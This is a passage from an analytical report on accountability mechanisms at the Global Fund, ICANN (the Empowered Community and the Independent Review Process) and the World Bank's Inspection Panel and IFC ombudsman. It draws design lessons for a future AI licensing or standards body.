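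When all ten members of each bloc are present, a two-thirds majority requires seven votes in each bloc. Any four members of one bloc can therefore block a motion that the other sixteen support. If only six, seven or eight members of a bloc attend, three can block it. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no because the rule counts members present, whereas the IAEA counts only votes cast. According to the Global Fund's voting procedures, the double majority also applies to the choice of executive director, so four members of either bloc can stop a candidate.

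This rule prevents donors from dictating terms and recipients from spending donors' money against the donors' will. It gives less protection to the five members from outside government. The eight donor governments can reach seven votes without the company and the foundation, and the seven developing countries can do so without the three civil society members. At a full meeting, those three can block a decision only if a government joins them.

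The board can also act without a vote. A motion then usually passes unless four members of one bloc object, but a motion to refuse funding passes unless four members of *each* bloc object. This makes it easier to withhold money than to grant it. An AI board could use a similar rule to make it easier to suspend a dangerous model than to license one.

The two blocs check each other, and each group selects its own representatives. But no outside group of stakeholders can dismiss the whole board. The board can also amend its own bylaws with the approval of the Swiss authority that supervises foundations. ICANN has a separate body that can dismiss nearly all of its board.

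### ICANN and the contract behind it

ICANN coordinates the unique names and numbers that computers use to find one another on the internet. Part of this work is clerical and is called the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. ICANN maintains the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .uk. It also gives large blocks of internet addresses to five regional registries to distribute, and keeps lists of codes used in technical standards. In addition, it coordinates policy for generic domains such as .com and .org, and has contracts with the companies that run them. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), it may not use this position to regulate what people publish online.

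From 2000 ICANN carried out the IANA functions under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which also had to authorize changes to the root zone. The department seldom interfered, but it could give the work to someone else. In March 2012 it cancelled its tender for a new contract because no bid met its requirements, and it did not choose ICANN again until July. ICANN therefore answered to one body, which had a clear standard and could impose a severe sanction.

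Other governments disliked that ICANN answered to the United States, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 the US Department of Commerce announced that it would give up its role if the internet community designed a replacement, and ruled out any plan that put governments in charge. Its contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016.

### From member to designator

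Many participants in ICANN feared that its board would answer to nobody once the contract ended. In February 2015, CircleID's *A Proposal for Creation of “Community Veto” Process* called for a veto over key board decisions and a way to recall directors who performed badly, to give "teeth to the presently unempowered ICANN community". According to ICANN's final accountability proposal, the group planning the transfer of the naming functions made its plan depend on several new powers, including powers to remove individual directors and recall the whole board. The community had the most leverage before the transfer, because the US government wanted its agreement. Afterwards, the board would have had less reason to accept new limits.

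California law lets a nonprofit corporation have members, with rights somewhat like those of shareholders. The first draft of the accountability plan would have made ICANN's constituent groups its members. The second would have combined them into a single legal person that would be the only member, as ICANNWiki describes. But the statute gives members some rights that bylaws cannot take away, and critics worried that a member might use them, for example, to vote to dissolve the corporation. ICANN's board opposed the model. In October 2015 the committee that speaks for individual internet users withdrew its support, according to Domain Mondo's *ALAC Withdraws Support for CCWG's Proposed ICANN Membership Model* (2015).

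The drafters settled on a "sole designator" instead. In California, a designator is someone who has the right to appoint directors under a corporation's bylaws and can also remove them. ICANNWiki's *CCWG-Accountability Work Stream 1* notes that the drafters' lawyers had warned that this model could not achieve all their goals. For example, a designator has no statutory right to reject a budget. The final plan wrote such powers into ICANN's bylaws and let the designator sue to enforce them.

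The Heritage Foundation's *Comment on the CCWG-Accountability Draft Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations* objected to the change to a designator model and strongly preferred membership. The designator model probably sacrificed less power than this objection suggests, because a designator that can dismiss the board can punish it for ignoring the designator's other powers. Unlike under membership, however, the board could try to remove powers that exist only in the bylaws. The drafters dealt with this by classing the most important provisions as "fundamental" bylaws, which the board cannot change without the designator's approval.

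### The five participants and their powers

The Empowered Community is ICANN's sole designator. It is a California association that has no staff or property and exists only to use its powers over ICANN. It consists of five groups within ICANN, called Decisional Participants.

| Participant | Whom it brings together | Directors it nominates |
|---|---|---|
| Address Supporting Organization (ASO) | Regional registries of internet addresses | 2 |
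| Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO) | Managers of national domains such as .uk | 2 |
| Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) | Companies that run or sell domains such as .com, and business and noncommercial users | 2 |
| At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) | Individual internet users | 1 |
| Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) | Governments | 0 |

A nominating committee chooses another eight directors, and ICANN's president has the sixteenth seat. The Empowered Community must appoint every nominee, so its real power over the board is its ability to remove directors. Directors must act in the interests of ICANN as a whole, not as representatives of those who nominated them, whereas members of the Global Fund's board represent their constituencies.

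When the Empowered Community makes a decision, each participant can support it, object or abstain, and each counts equally.

| Decision | Support needed | Objections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget, operating plan or strategic plan | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| Reject an ordinary change to the bylaws | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Approve a change to the fundamental bylaws, or a sale of substantially all of ICANN's assets | 3 of 5 | 1 |
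| Remove a director whom the nominating committee chose | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Remove a director whom a participant nominated | Three-quarters within that participant | Not applicable |
| Recall all directors except the president | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| Begin arbitration over whether the board broke the bylaws | 3 of 5 | 1 |

Where a decision needs four supporters, the limit on objections has no effect, because only one participant is left to object. Any two participants can block such a decision by staying silent, which counts as abstaining. Where three supporters are enough, two participants have to object openly to block it.

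ICANN's bylaws provide for a caretaker budget if the community rejects the proposed one, a fallback the IPCC lacks. The community can therefore use this veto without stopping the work that keeps the internet running.

### Recalling the board

A recall starts when an individual petitions one of the five participants under that participant's petition rules. The participant has 21 days to accept or reject the petition. If it accepts, it must find two more participants to support the petition within seven days of the end of that period. Otherwise the process stops.

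If three participants support the petition, ICANN must hold a community forum, normally within 21 days, including at least one meeting in person. The full board is expected to attend and answer questions. The forum makes no decision, but the petition's supporters can withdraw it if they agree that the board has resolved the problem. Each participant then has another 21 days to take a position. If four support the recall, every director except the president loses office as soon as ICANN's secretary receives notice.

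The whole process takes up to 70 days, or longer if the forum waits for ICANN's next public meeting. The Empowered Community must name interim directors when it dismisses the old board, and it has 120 days to replace the interim directors. If the old board refused to leave, the community could go to court without first using ICANN's own review procedures.

ICANN's directors could hardly win a case like José Bustani's over the lack of a fair process. Before taking their seats, they sign a letter accepting that the Empowered Community may remove them "at any time and for any reason". The letter also contains their resignation, which takes effect automatically if the community removes them. The rules for dismissing a single director require an invitation to talk before the petition goes ahead, and a public forum, but no independent panel has to find that the director did anything wrong.

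This is defensible for a board that coordinates domain names, since four groups with different interests have to agree before they can remove all its members. It would be riskier for the head of an AI inspectorate, who might have to make findings that most of those groups disliked.

### When the board follows governments' advice

Governments have special influence over ICANN's board even though their officials cannot be directors. The board needs a 60 percent vote to reject consensus advice from the governments' committee. Without some limit, governments could press the board into a decision and then use their vote in the Empowered Community to protect that decision from challenge.

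The bylaws therefore stop the governments' committee from voting on a challenge, though it can still give its opinion, if the board has recorded that the committee's consensus advice was a material factor in the decision. Decisions that normally need four supporters out of five then need three out of four. Those that normally need three still need three, which is slightly harder with one fewer possible supporter. In a recall, the committee loses its vote only if arbitrators have found that the board broke the articles or bylaws by following the committee's advice.

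The IAEA has no comparable rule for members with a direct stake in a decision. Under ICANN's rule, however, the board itself determines whether the advice was a material factor. A board that expected governments to defend it would therefore have a reason to say that the advice was not material.

ICANN treats its other participants more generously. If an ordinary bylaw change comes solely from a policy that one of the three supporting organizations developed, the community can reject the change only if that organization supports the rejection. This requirement protects policies that participants may have spent years negotiating, but an AI board that copied it would let a group of developers write a rule and then prevent everyone else from overturning it.

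### Ten years of use

The Empowered Community has mostly approved proposals that nobody opposed. It held its first forum in June 2017, on a plan to make a new board committee responsible for requests to reconsider ICANN's decisions (Digital Watch, *Empowered community’s cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments*, 2017). The bylaws now include that committee. BTW Media's *The empowered community that is not a member* reports further approvals in 2023 and July 2026.

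The 2026 bylaw changes concerned how the community monitors the IANA functions. They allowed substitutes on one committee and changed the timing of two kinds of review. The ASO supported them after finding no operational impact on the people it represents, according to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026). Four participants voted in favor and the governments' committee abstained. The changes needed this vote to take effect, so the community could have blocked them, but the case did not test whether it would use that power against the board's wishes.

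ALAC has twice tried to challenge the board. In June 2025 it asked the other participants to join a request that the board reconsider its postponement of a scheduled accountability review, but none did. BTW Media reports that the ccNSO shared ALAC's concern about the delays but wanted to pause and rethink the system of reviews first. ALAC later complained that the others had dismissed its petition "without explanation", which is hard to reconcile with the ccNSO's published reasons.

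In May 2026 the board adopted a bylaw change that the Number Resource Organization's *Notice to the ASO Community on Approval Action Community Forum* (2026) describes as a "temporary pause and reset mechanism" for the reviews. ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) argued that the board was trying to legitimize its failure to hold overdue reviews. In a letter asking the other participants for support, ALAC (2026) suggested that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way".

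ALAC needed the support of one other participant before the community would hold a forum. Wheeler (2026), in *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*, informed the participants that the deadline had passed on 8 June with no supporters. According to BTW Media, the ASO declined because its consultation had produced no comments in favor, and the ccNSO declined after a special meeting. The bylaw change stood. Wheeler also recorded that nobody had petitioned against the budgets and plans the board approved at the same time.

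There may have been other failed attempts earlier. At a forum that June, Avri Doria, a former ICANN director, mentioned having been part of "several unsuccessful appeals" to the Empowered Community (ICANN, 2026). The community does not appear to have rejected a budget, removed a director or recalled the board in its first ten years.

### The sale of .org

The most serious dispute about ICANN's decisions in those years ended without the Empowered Community using any of its powers. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the registry that runs the .org domain to a private equity firm, Ethos Capital, for $1.135 billion. Charities and campaign groups, which have many of the more than ten million .org addresses, feared that a profit-seeking owner would raise prices or give in to pressure to shut down sites. The sale would also have left the registry with $360 million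 of debt.

ICANN could stop the sale of .org's registry because its contract with the registry required ICANN's consent to a change of control. The Empowered Community could not veto that consent. It can block a sale of ICANN's own assets, but the registry was not one of them. If the board had consented, the community could have gone to arbitration over a breach of the bylaws or begun to remove directors, but the sale might have been complete by then.

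California's attorney general could intervene because the office supervises California public-benefit corporations, including ICANN. Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, asked ICANN for documents in January 2020. On 15 April he urged it to reject the sale and warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect Californians and the nonprofit community. On 30 April ICANN's board refused its consent, citing the debt and the change from a nonprofit owner to one with obligations to investors.

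The timing suggests that Becerra's letter mattered, but the board might have refused anyway. Nonprofits had campaigned against the sale for months, and members of the US Congress had objected to it. Unlike the Empowered Community, the attorney general could act alone, before the decision, on a matter not covered by any list of powers.

That ability works against the purpose of the transition, which was supposed to end one government's special power over ICANN. An official elected only by Californians still had leverage that no foreign minister could match. Becerra used it on behalf of nonprofits around the world, but a successor could use it to please California voters. The founders of a private AI standards body would face the same problem, because choosing where to incorporate it would also mean choosing its outside supervisor.

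### Whether the community can discipline the board

Supporters of the Empowered Community can say that it replaced a single government department with five groups and gave them legal powers that courts can enforce. Critics doubt that these groups represent the internet's users and that enough of them will ever agree to use these powers.

The doubt about representation is partly justified. ALAC claims to represent the interests of more than six billion internet users, but presumably few of them have heard of it. An individual cannot petition the Empowered Community directly and must first persuade one of its participants. Three of the five participants consist wholly or partly of organizations that depend on ICANN for addresses, domains or contracts. These organizations have a good claim to be heard because ICANN's decisions affect them, but they might be reluctant to punish a board for being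 too lenient toward them.

One reply is that no electorate could represent all users, and the Department of Commerce did not either. Another is that the participants' interests differ enough to prevent any one group from taking over. For example, the three supporting organizations cannot recall the board unless users or governments join them. Both replies are good reasons to think an industry group would find it hard to misuse the powers, but neither is a reason to think users could ever use them. Users and governments together have two votes, which is enough to block a recall but not to win any decision that needs several participants.

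The record supports the objection to the thresholds less well. ALAC's two petitions failed because no other participant supported them, so they would have failed even if two votes had been enough. Lack of time was not the main obstacle either. ALAC filed its 2026 petition on the last possible day, which left the others only a week to respond, but in 2025 they had 21 days and the result was the same. The other participants either disagreed with ALAC or did not care enough to act.

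High thresholds also prevent a small faction from using a recall to remove fifteen directors at once from a body that the whole internet relies on. BTW Media adds that the threat of a recall may lead the board to consult more carefully, so a lack of recalls does not prove that the power is useless. That is true in principle, but the dispute over reviews shows little sign of it. ALAC had raised its concerns in the public consultation, and it says the board adopted few, if any, of its recommendations. The board may have judged correctly that ALAC was isolated.

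The early requirement for a second supporter is harder to defend than the final thresholds. It ended both of ALAC's challenges before the board had to answer them at a forum. BTW Media proposes a non-binding hearing at this stage, which would cost little because the rules already allow most forums to be held online. One participant could then make the board explain itself in public, while a veto or a recall would still need a coalition. An AI board would need such a hearing even more than ICANN does, because the group that first noticed a danger might have only a few weeks to convince the others.

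## Whether independent review rulings bind ICANN's board

ALAC could not make ICANN's board answer its complaints because no other group would support it. Anyone directly harmed by an ICANN decision can start the Independent Review Process (IRP) without such support. In an IRP, outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN broke its articles of incorporation or bylaws. The five claimants discussed here all won their main argument, but only two got what they wanted from ICANN.

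### What the arbitrators can decide

ICANN's bylaws let a claimant challenge what the board, an officer or the staff did or failed to do, but they exclude disputes about internet addresses, technical codes and the assignment of country domains. The board adopted a separate review mechanism for country domains in June 2025 and wants to extend it to those in non-Latin scripts, according to Domain Brief's *ICANN beschließt Regeln für internationalisierte Länderendungen und lehnt eine Prüfstufe ab*.

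Each side picks one arbitrator, and those two pick the third. The panel examines the dispute afresh, without presuming that ICANN was right, but it may not overrule a policy merely because it would have preferred another. In claims about the directors' fiduciary duties, the panel must also accept any decision within the range of reasonable business judgment. It could therefore find that the board skipped a required procedure, but not that the board set the wrong price for a domain.

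ICANN pays the arbitrators, and each side normally pays its own lawyers. The bylaws call for a decision within six months of filing, but all five cases took much longer.

| Claimant | Dispute | Filing to ruling | What the claimant eventually got |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM Registry | Refusal of .xxx | About 2 years | The domain |
| DotConnectAfrica (DCA) | Refusal of .africa | 20 months | A new evaluation, which it failed |
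| Amazon | Refusal of .amazon | 16 months | The domain |
| Afilias | Award of .web to a rival | 30 months | Some costs, then a confidential settlement |
| Namecheap | End of price caps on .org and .info | 34 months | A new board decision with the same result |

An AI developer that waited this long for a ruling on a refused license might have stopped selling the model by then.

### Three rulings under the old bylaws

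In 2010, ICM Registry won the first IRP, which concerned its application to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. The panel found that ICM had met the criteria and that ICANN had not assessed its application fairly, according to ICANNWiki's *ICM v. ICANN*. The passage quoted in Tonkin's *Independent Review Panel decision regarding .xxx* shows that the arbitrators owed the board no deference but considered their ruling advisory, so the board could have ignored it. The board accepted specific findings that June, as ICANN (2010) recorded, and .xxx opened the following year. The case cost ICM $3.5 million, about nine times the initial estimate, according to The Register (2010).

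ICANN then rewrote the standard of review in its bylaws so that panels would focus on whether directors had a conflict of interest, had enough facts and used independent judgment. In the next case, ICANN argued that this standard required deference to the board. The arbitrators disagreed, but being able to change the standard after losing gave ICANN some control over the panels that judged it. Since 2016 the rules of the IRP have been fundamental bylaws, which the board cannot change alone.

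In the next case, DCA, a nonprofit registered in Mauritius, was competing for .africa with a South African company that the African Union Commission supported. ICANN rejected DCA's application in 2013 after its committee of governments advised against it. While DCA's claim was pending, ICANN signed a contract with the rival, and the panel ordered ICANN to stop processing .africa until the case was over.

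The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2015) explains why the arbitrators considered their rulings binding. ICANN had adopted the rules of an arbitration service, and arbitration normally binds both sides. The bylaws did not describe the rulings as advisory. Applicants had also given up their right to sue, so an advisory process would have left them with "a remedial scheme with no teeth". This is a good argument about what the rules ought to mean, but the arbitrators were deciding the extent of their own power. The ICM panel had also reached the opposite conclusion under an earlier version of the bylaws.

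The former chair of the governments' committee testified that the committee had given no rationale for its advice. The panel held that the board should at least have investigated before rejecting the application. It recommended that ICANN resume the evaluation, and the board did so a week later, according to Domain Mondo's *DCA Trust IRP Decision* (2015). Because the board complied, it remained unclear whether ICANN could have refused. DCA still needed the support of 60 percent of African governments and had asked for up to 18 months to gather it, but it failed the evaluation, and its rival got the domain in 2017. DCA's failure is weak evidence that ICANN evaded the ruling, because DCA had won only the right to a fair evaluation.

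Amazon's complaint was similar. Its application for .amazon had received all 41 possible points in ICANN's initial review, but Brazil and Peru objected to a company controlling the name of a region they shared. ICANN's committee of governments advised against the application by consensus, without giving reasons or letting Amazon submit a written statement. ICANN rejected the application in 2014, although one independent expert had found that the region would suffer no material harm and another had found that neither country had a legal right to the name.

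In the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2017), a majority of the arbitrators held that ICANN had in effect given governments a veto that its rules did not allow. A senior ICANN executive had testified that consensus advice from governments was too hard for the board to reject. The panel told the board to reach its own judgment and explain it. The board then spent years trying to broker an agreement between Amazon and the governments, and Amazon got its domains in 2020, eight years after applying.

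### What became binding in 2016

The bylaws that accompanied the end of US oversight settled the dispute over whether rulings were only advisory. Under them, the Independent Review Process (IRP) is a "final, binding arbitration process" whose decisions courts can enforce without reexamining the facts or the law. The board must publicly accept or reject each decision and give its reasons, but a decision it rejects is still binding, and the claimant can go to court to enforce it. When the Empowered Community wins a case, the board has 30 days to comply.

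The panel's powers remain narrow. It can declare that ICANN broke its rules, decide who pays certain costs, and recommend that ICANN suspend a decision. Claimants can also ask for temporary protection while a case is pending. The bylaws do not list a power to award a domain or cancel a contract. A court can enforce the panel's finding that ICANN broke its rules, but that finding may not require ICANN to change its decision.

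ICANN (2021) called the dispute over .web the first test of the strengthened process. In 2016, Nu Dot Co won the right to .web at auction for $135 million. Verisign, which runs .com, had supplied the money in return for a promise that it would later get the domain. Afilias, the second-highest bidder, said this arrangement broke the auction rules.

The panel found in May 2021 that ICANN's staff had moved toward a contract with Nu Dot Co without deciding whether Afilias's complaint was justified, and that the board had failed to stop them. It refused to disqualify Nu Dot Co, reasoning that ICANN had the expertise and should decide first. According to ICANN's *Consideration of Final Declaration in the Afilias Domains No. 3 Limited* (2022), the board agreed to reimburse Afilias about $929,000. The panel had also recommended putting .web on hold until the board had considered the complaint, but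 the board described that recommendation as non-binding.

The board did consider it, but took 16 months after the ruling became final, Domain Incite reports. It decided in Nu Dot Co's favor in April 2023. ICANN blacked out every reference to the contents of the agreement with Verisign in its published reasons, so outsiders could not check its reasoning on the main point in dispute.

Altanovo, the successor to Afilias, challenged the second decision in July 2023. The new panel held its hearing in November 2025, and the case was still open in June 2026, according to BTW Media. Verisign took control of .web in July 2026 (Domain Name Wire, 2026). Verisign said the parties had resolved all their disputes on confidential terms. The trade journalist Kevin Murphy (2026) infers in *web could be a huge payday for Verisign* that Verisign paid Altanovo to drop the case. No panel appears to have ruled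 publicly on whether the board's second decision was lawful.

### Namecheap and the missing price caps

Namecheap sells domain names to the public and buys them wholesale from the companies that run each domain. In 2019 ICANN's staff renewed the contracts for .org and .info without the old 10 percent limit on annual wholesale price increases. ICANN had received more than 3,200 comments on the .org contract, which were overwhelmingly opposed. Namecheap filed its claim before any excessive increase had occurred, but the panel let the case proceed because the contracts ran for ten years and already exposed Namecheap to the risk of higher prices.

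In December 2022 the arbitrators ruled that removing the caps was a policy choice for the board, which had never formally made it. They also found that ICANN had not been open enough about its reasoning and had not properly considered the global public interest. But according to BTW Media, they refused to cancel the contracts or restore the caps. The companies running .org and .info, which had signed those contracts, were not parties to the case. The arbitrators recommended that the board study the market and seek new terms if it concluded that caps would serve the public.

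ICANN hired an economist, who concluded in 2024 that neither domain had substantial and lasting market power, partly because .org's wholesale price had not risen since the caps ended. Namecheap objected that the report underestimated how hard it is for an established organization to change its address. The objection has some force, because a few years of restraint are weak evidence of what an operator could charge over the rest of a ten-year contract. In November 2024 the board formally decided to leave the contracts unchanged.

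In February 2025 a Los Angeles judge confirmed the panel's award in Namecheap's case as a court judgment. In July the court refused to order ICANN to carry out the panel's recommendations, because a judge enforcing an award cannot add to it. Namecheap had also started a second independent review in September 2024, but withdrew it in November 2025 before the arbitrators reached the merits.

### The standing panel and the ban on lawsuits

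Until recently, ICANN also lacked the permanent group of arbitrators its rules required. The DCA panel complained in 2014 that ICANN had not explained why it failed to create one. The 2016 bylaws required at least seven members, but ICANN did not announce the first 12 until September 2024. They serve five-year terms, and ICANN can remove them only for causes such as corruption or fraud.

The long delay in forming the standing panel mattered because appeals from a three-person panel go to the full standing panel, so for years nobody could hear them. Claimants also had to find outside arbitrators for each case. ICANN may not have delayed on purpose, since its community groups had to nominate the members. Still, ICANN was responsible for starting the process, and an organization under review should not have that much influence over when its reviewers take office. It is too early to tell whether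 the standing panel will make cases faster.

ICANN lacks the immunity of a treaty organization, but it obtained similar protection by contract, requiring applicants for new domains in 2012 to promise not to challenge its decisions in court. In 2016 a federal judge saw serious questions about whether California law allowed such a waiver and temporarily barred ICANN from handing over .africa. Domain Mondo's *New gTLD AFRICA Litigation* (2016) follows the case.

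Later court rulings favored ICANN. Ruby Glen, another applicant for .web, sued over the auction. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of its case because Ruby Glen could still use the IRP. DCA's lawsuit moved to a California court, where DCA lost in 2019. DCA had persuaded the arbitrators that their rulings must be binding because it could not sue, and the judge held that it could not then sue. An appeals court agreed in 2021.

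As in *Waite and Kennedy*, the judges in Ruby Glen's case relied on the existence of another remedy. But the IRP is a limited substitute for a court. A court might award damages or cancel a contract, while an applicant that waives its right to sue is left with a panel whose listed powers include neither. Founders of a private AI standards body could reasonably ask applicants to use arbitration instead of the courts, but only if they gave the arbitrators enough power to repair the harm.

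### Winning the case and getting the decision changed

A ruling can bind ICANN without giving the claimant a remedy. Even a ruling that is not binding and gives no remedy may deter ICANN from repeating the mistake. BTW Media argues that the Independent Review Process (IRP) is much stronger than a consultation because neutral outsiders can examine evidence, find a violation and publish their reasons. ICANN has lost important IRP cases and had to reimburse costs.

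However, CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* points out that applicants can win a ruling without getting the domain. The five cases support this. ICM and Amazon got their domains under the old bylaws, even though the ICM ruling was expressly advisory. The binding rules applied to Afilias and Namecheap, but the board reached the same result again in both cases.

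The new wording probably did not cause this difference. ICM and Amazon had no competitors for their domains, so ICANN could grant their requests without taking anything from anyone else. Afilias wanted a domain that another company had won at auction, and Namecheap wanted to change contracts that two other companies had signed. Temporary protection may therefore matter more than the final ruling. The DCA panel kept .africa available by freezing the process, whereas Namecheap was challenging contracts already in force.

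Sending a decision back to the board is also normal, since courts often tell a government agency to decide again, and the agency may lawfully reach the same conclusion for better reasons. If arbitrators always gave winning claimants what they asked for, they would be running ICANN's programs themselves. The weakness is that nobody has tested the board's second decisions. Namecheap and Altanovo both began a second challenge, but neither got a ruling. In the Kadi case, by contrast, judges also reviewed the second asset freeze and struck it down.

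It is harder to judge whether the rulings deter future violations. The Amazon panel criticized the same reliance on governments' advice as the DCA panel had, but ICANN had rejected Amazon's application before the DCA ruling, so the repetition does not show that ICANN failed to learn from that ruling. After the Namecheap case, the board asked its chief executive to consider clearer procedures for decisions and public comments, but BTW Media had found no published result by the end of July 2026. The financial penalty is mild, because ICANN pays it from its own budget and the directors lose nothing personally.

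BTW Media proposes a short follow-up procedure to check whether ICANN has complied with a ruling, without reopening the whole case. An AI licensing body would need something similar. Arbitrators should not be able to license a model they lack the expertise to test, but the panel that ruled against the agency could keep the case, set a deadline for a new decision and review the reasons within a few weeks. The agency could refuse the license again, but it would have to justify the refusal to a panel that already knew what it had done wrong.

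## Complaints by affected people at the World Bank

The World Bank lends governments money for projects such as dams and roads. Since 1994, people harmed by these projects have been able to complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel, three outsiders who report to its board. Two villagers can start an investigation with a letter, whereas the claimants who won at ICANN were companies and organizations that could sustain years of arbitration. No international organization had offered anything like the Panel before, according to the law professors Bradlow and Hunter in Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). Other development institutions have since set up more than two dozen similar mechanisms, by the Panel's count.

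### The Narmada dam and the Morse review

The Panel grew out of a dispute over the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada River. In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend $450 million for the dam and its canals. The reservoir would displace at least 100,000 people, and years of protest made the project an embarrassment. In 1991 the Bank's president, Barber Conable, asked Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, to lead an independent review. Morse's team reported in June 1992 that the Bank had gone ahead without the resettlement plans and environmental studies its own policies required, and advised it to step back. The Bank's board voted that October to continue on certain conditions. In March 1993, as the deadline for meeting those conditions approached, India gave up the rest of the loan. It later finished the dam without the Bank.

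Morse's review happened only because the Bank's president agreed to it. Campaigners wanted a permanent body to which affected people could complain directly, and members of the US Congress threatened to withhold money for the Bank's poorest borrowers until the Bank created one. The Bank's board set one up in September 1993. Bretton Woods Project's *New book examines key Bank accountability mechanism* (2003) credits the campaigners, but they probably needed the pressure from Congress, because the United States was the Bank's largest funder.

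### From complaint to action plan

The World Bank (2025) set the current rules in a resolution in March 2025. A complaint must come from at least two people in the borrowing country who have a common interest, though a representative can act for them. They have to allege that the Bank seriously violated its own operational policies, that this has harmed or will harm them, and that they raised the problem with Bank staff without getting an adequate response. The Panel cannot hear complaints about purchasing contracts or about harm for which only the borrower is responsible. For recent projects, the right to complain ends fifteen months after the loan closes.

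| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the complaint | Management | 21 business days |
| Eligibility decision and recommendation on whether to investigate | Panel | 21 business days |
| Authorization of the investigation | Board | Normal period for circulating papers |
| Offer of mediation | Dispute Resolution Service | 30 business days |
| Investigation and findings | Panel | Set by the Panel for each case |
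| Response and action plan | Management | Six weeks |
| Decision on the action plan | Board | None stated |

The board must authorize any investigation. In the 1990s, directors argued about the merits at this stage and rejected several investigations. Since 1999, they have had to approve any investigation the Panel recommends, unless the complaint fails a technical test, such as whether it was filed in time.

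The investigators can question any staff member and see all relevant records, but they need the government's consent to visit the country. They judge harm by whether people are worse off than they would have been without the project. If the Bank promised a village a clinic and never built it, this would not count as harm.

The complainants can read the full report before the board considers it, but only at a Bank office, over two working days, and without copying or photographing anything. Management has to consult them about the action plan in the same period, so they must respond without a copy to show a lawyer or an engineer. The report becomes public within two weeks after the board considers it.

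Several rules protect the Panel's members from pressure. Each serves a single five-year term, so members don't need to please the board to be reappointed. No one who worked for the World Bank Group in the previous two years can join, and members can never work for it afterwards. Only the board can remove them, and only for cause. But the Bank's president nominates them, they must consult the Bank's lawyers about the Bank's rights and obligations, and the board has the final say on what the resolution means.

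The Panel cannot order a remedy. It also cannot recommend one, although its counterparts at comparable development banks can, according to the World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026). After the Panel describes management's failures, management writes the plan for correcting them. The Panel needs the board's agreement to check whether management has carried out the plan. It first recommended such a check in fiscal year 2025, for a project in Togo, according to the Inspection Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change*.

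The Bank also writes the policies that the Panel judges it by. If staff fully comply with a bad policy and people suffer as a result, the Panel cannot find a breach.

### How often complaints lead to a remedy

Bradlow and Hunter put the total at 186 complaints, or about six a year, concerning projects in 56 countries. The World Bank Group Task Force found that the Inspection Panel gets few cases relative to the Bank's portfolio and has stricter eligibility rules than its counterparts. Many people also don't know that the Panel exists. Borrowers have no duty to tell them, and villagers may not know that the Bank is paying for the road being built through their land.

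Some complaints have led to major changes in the Bank's projects and lending. The first complaint, in 1994, was about the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project the following year. In Papua New Guinea, the Bank and the government redesigned a farming project after the Panel found breaches, and the Bank stopped lending for palm oil while it wrote new rules, according to Accountability Counsel's *Ramanie Kunanayagam Appointed as Inspection Panel’s Newest Member*.

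Few complaints lead to remedial action. Accountability Counsel, a group that represents complainants, studied all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 accountability mechanisms through 2022 and found that only 15 percent led to any identifiable commitment (*A mirror and a map for the next generation of Accountability Mechanisms*, 2025). An earlier tally, *Do Accountability Mechanisms Remediate Harm?*, covered 1,897 closed complaints. Of these, 710 were eligible and 495 led to an investigation report or a mediated agreement. Institutions or their clients made commitments in 260 cases and took remedial action in 155.

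About 8 percent of the closed complaints therefore produced some remedy. This figure makes the mechanisms look worse than they are, because some of the ineligible complaints presumably concerned matters that no such office should handle. Among eligible complaints the share is 22 percent, which is still low for complaints that have already passed a demanding test. Commitments are also unreliable, since two in five had not led to recorded action. However, neither remedy rate can include the harm that staff avoided because they expected an investigation.

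### Mediation instead of findings

In September 2020 the board added a Dispute Resolution Service. Once the board has authorized an investigation, the complainants and the borrowing government can choose mediation, which can last up to a year, or eighteen months if both agree. If they reach an agreement, the Panel closes the case; otherwise, it investigates.

The Bank is not a party to the mediation and may attend only as an observer. An agreement may give people new land or better compensation sooner than an investigation would, but nobody determines whether the Bank broke its rules. This can be good for the complainants but harm the next community, whose project the same staff may supervise in the same way.

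The task force examined two early mediations, in Uganda and Cameroon. It found that the deadline had helped the parties agree but had left some issues that took months more to negotiate. It objected to making people wait for the Panel's recommendation before they could choose mediation. Outside reviewers had raised much the same objection in 2024 and had urged simpler entry rules. In January 2025 the board abolished the post of the official who had headed both offices, so each now reports to the board separately (Inspection Panel, 2025), but it did not change the entry rules.

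### The IFC's ombudsman and Jam v. IFC

The International Finance Corporation (IFC) is the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. Complaints about its projects go to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which dates from 1999. The CAO has more freedom than the Panel, because it can open an investigation without the board's approval, recommend remedies and monitor what management does. Its eligibility rules are also easier to meet, which helps explain why it had 46 open cases in the task force's count, against ten for the Panel. CAO (2025) reports that IFC adopted 88 percent of the CAO's recommendations in its action plans in fiscal year 2025.

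IFC can still disregard the CAO's findings. In 2008 it lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant at Mundra, on the coast of Gujarat, India. The CAO found in 2013 that IFC had not done enough to protect local fishing communities, but IFC's management rejected most of the criticism. Fishermen and farmers, including Budha Ismail Jam, sued IFC in Washington in 2015.

The US Supreme Court ruled for the plaintiffs in 2019, by seven votes to one, holding that IFC had no more immunity than a foreign government. But under American law, people can sue a foreign government over commercial activity only if the activity has a sufficient connection to the United States. The plaintiffs argued that IFC had made its mistakes at its headquarters in Washington. A district court ruled against them in 2020, finding that the case was about how a company ran a power plant in India, and an appeals court agreed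 in 2021. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time, so no court decided whether IFC had wronged the plaintiffs.

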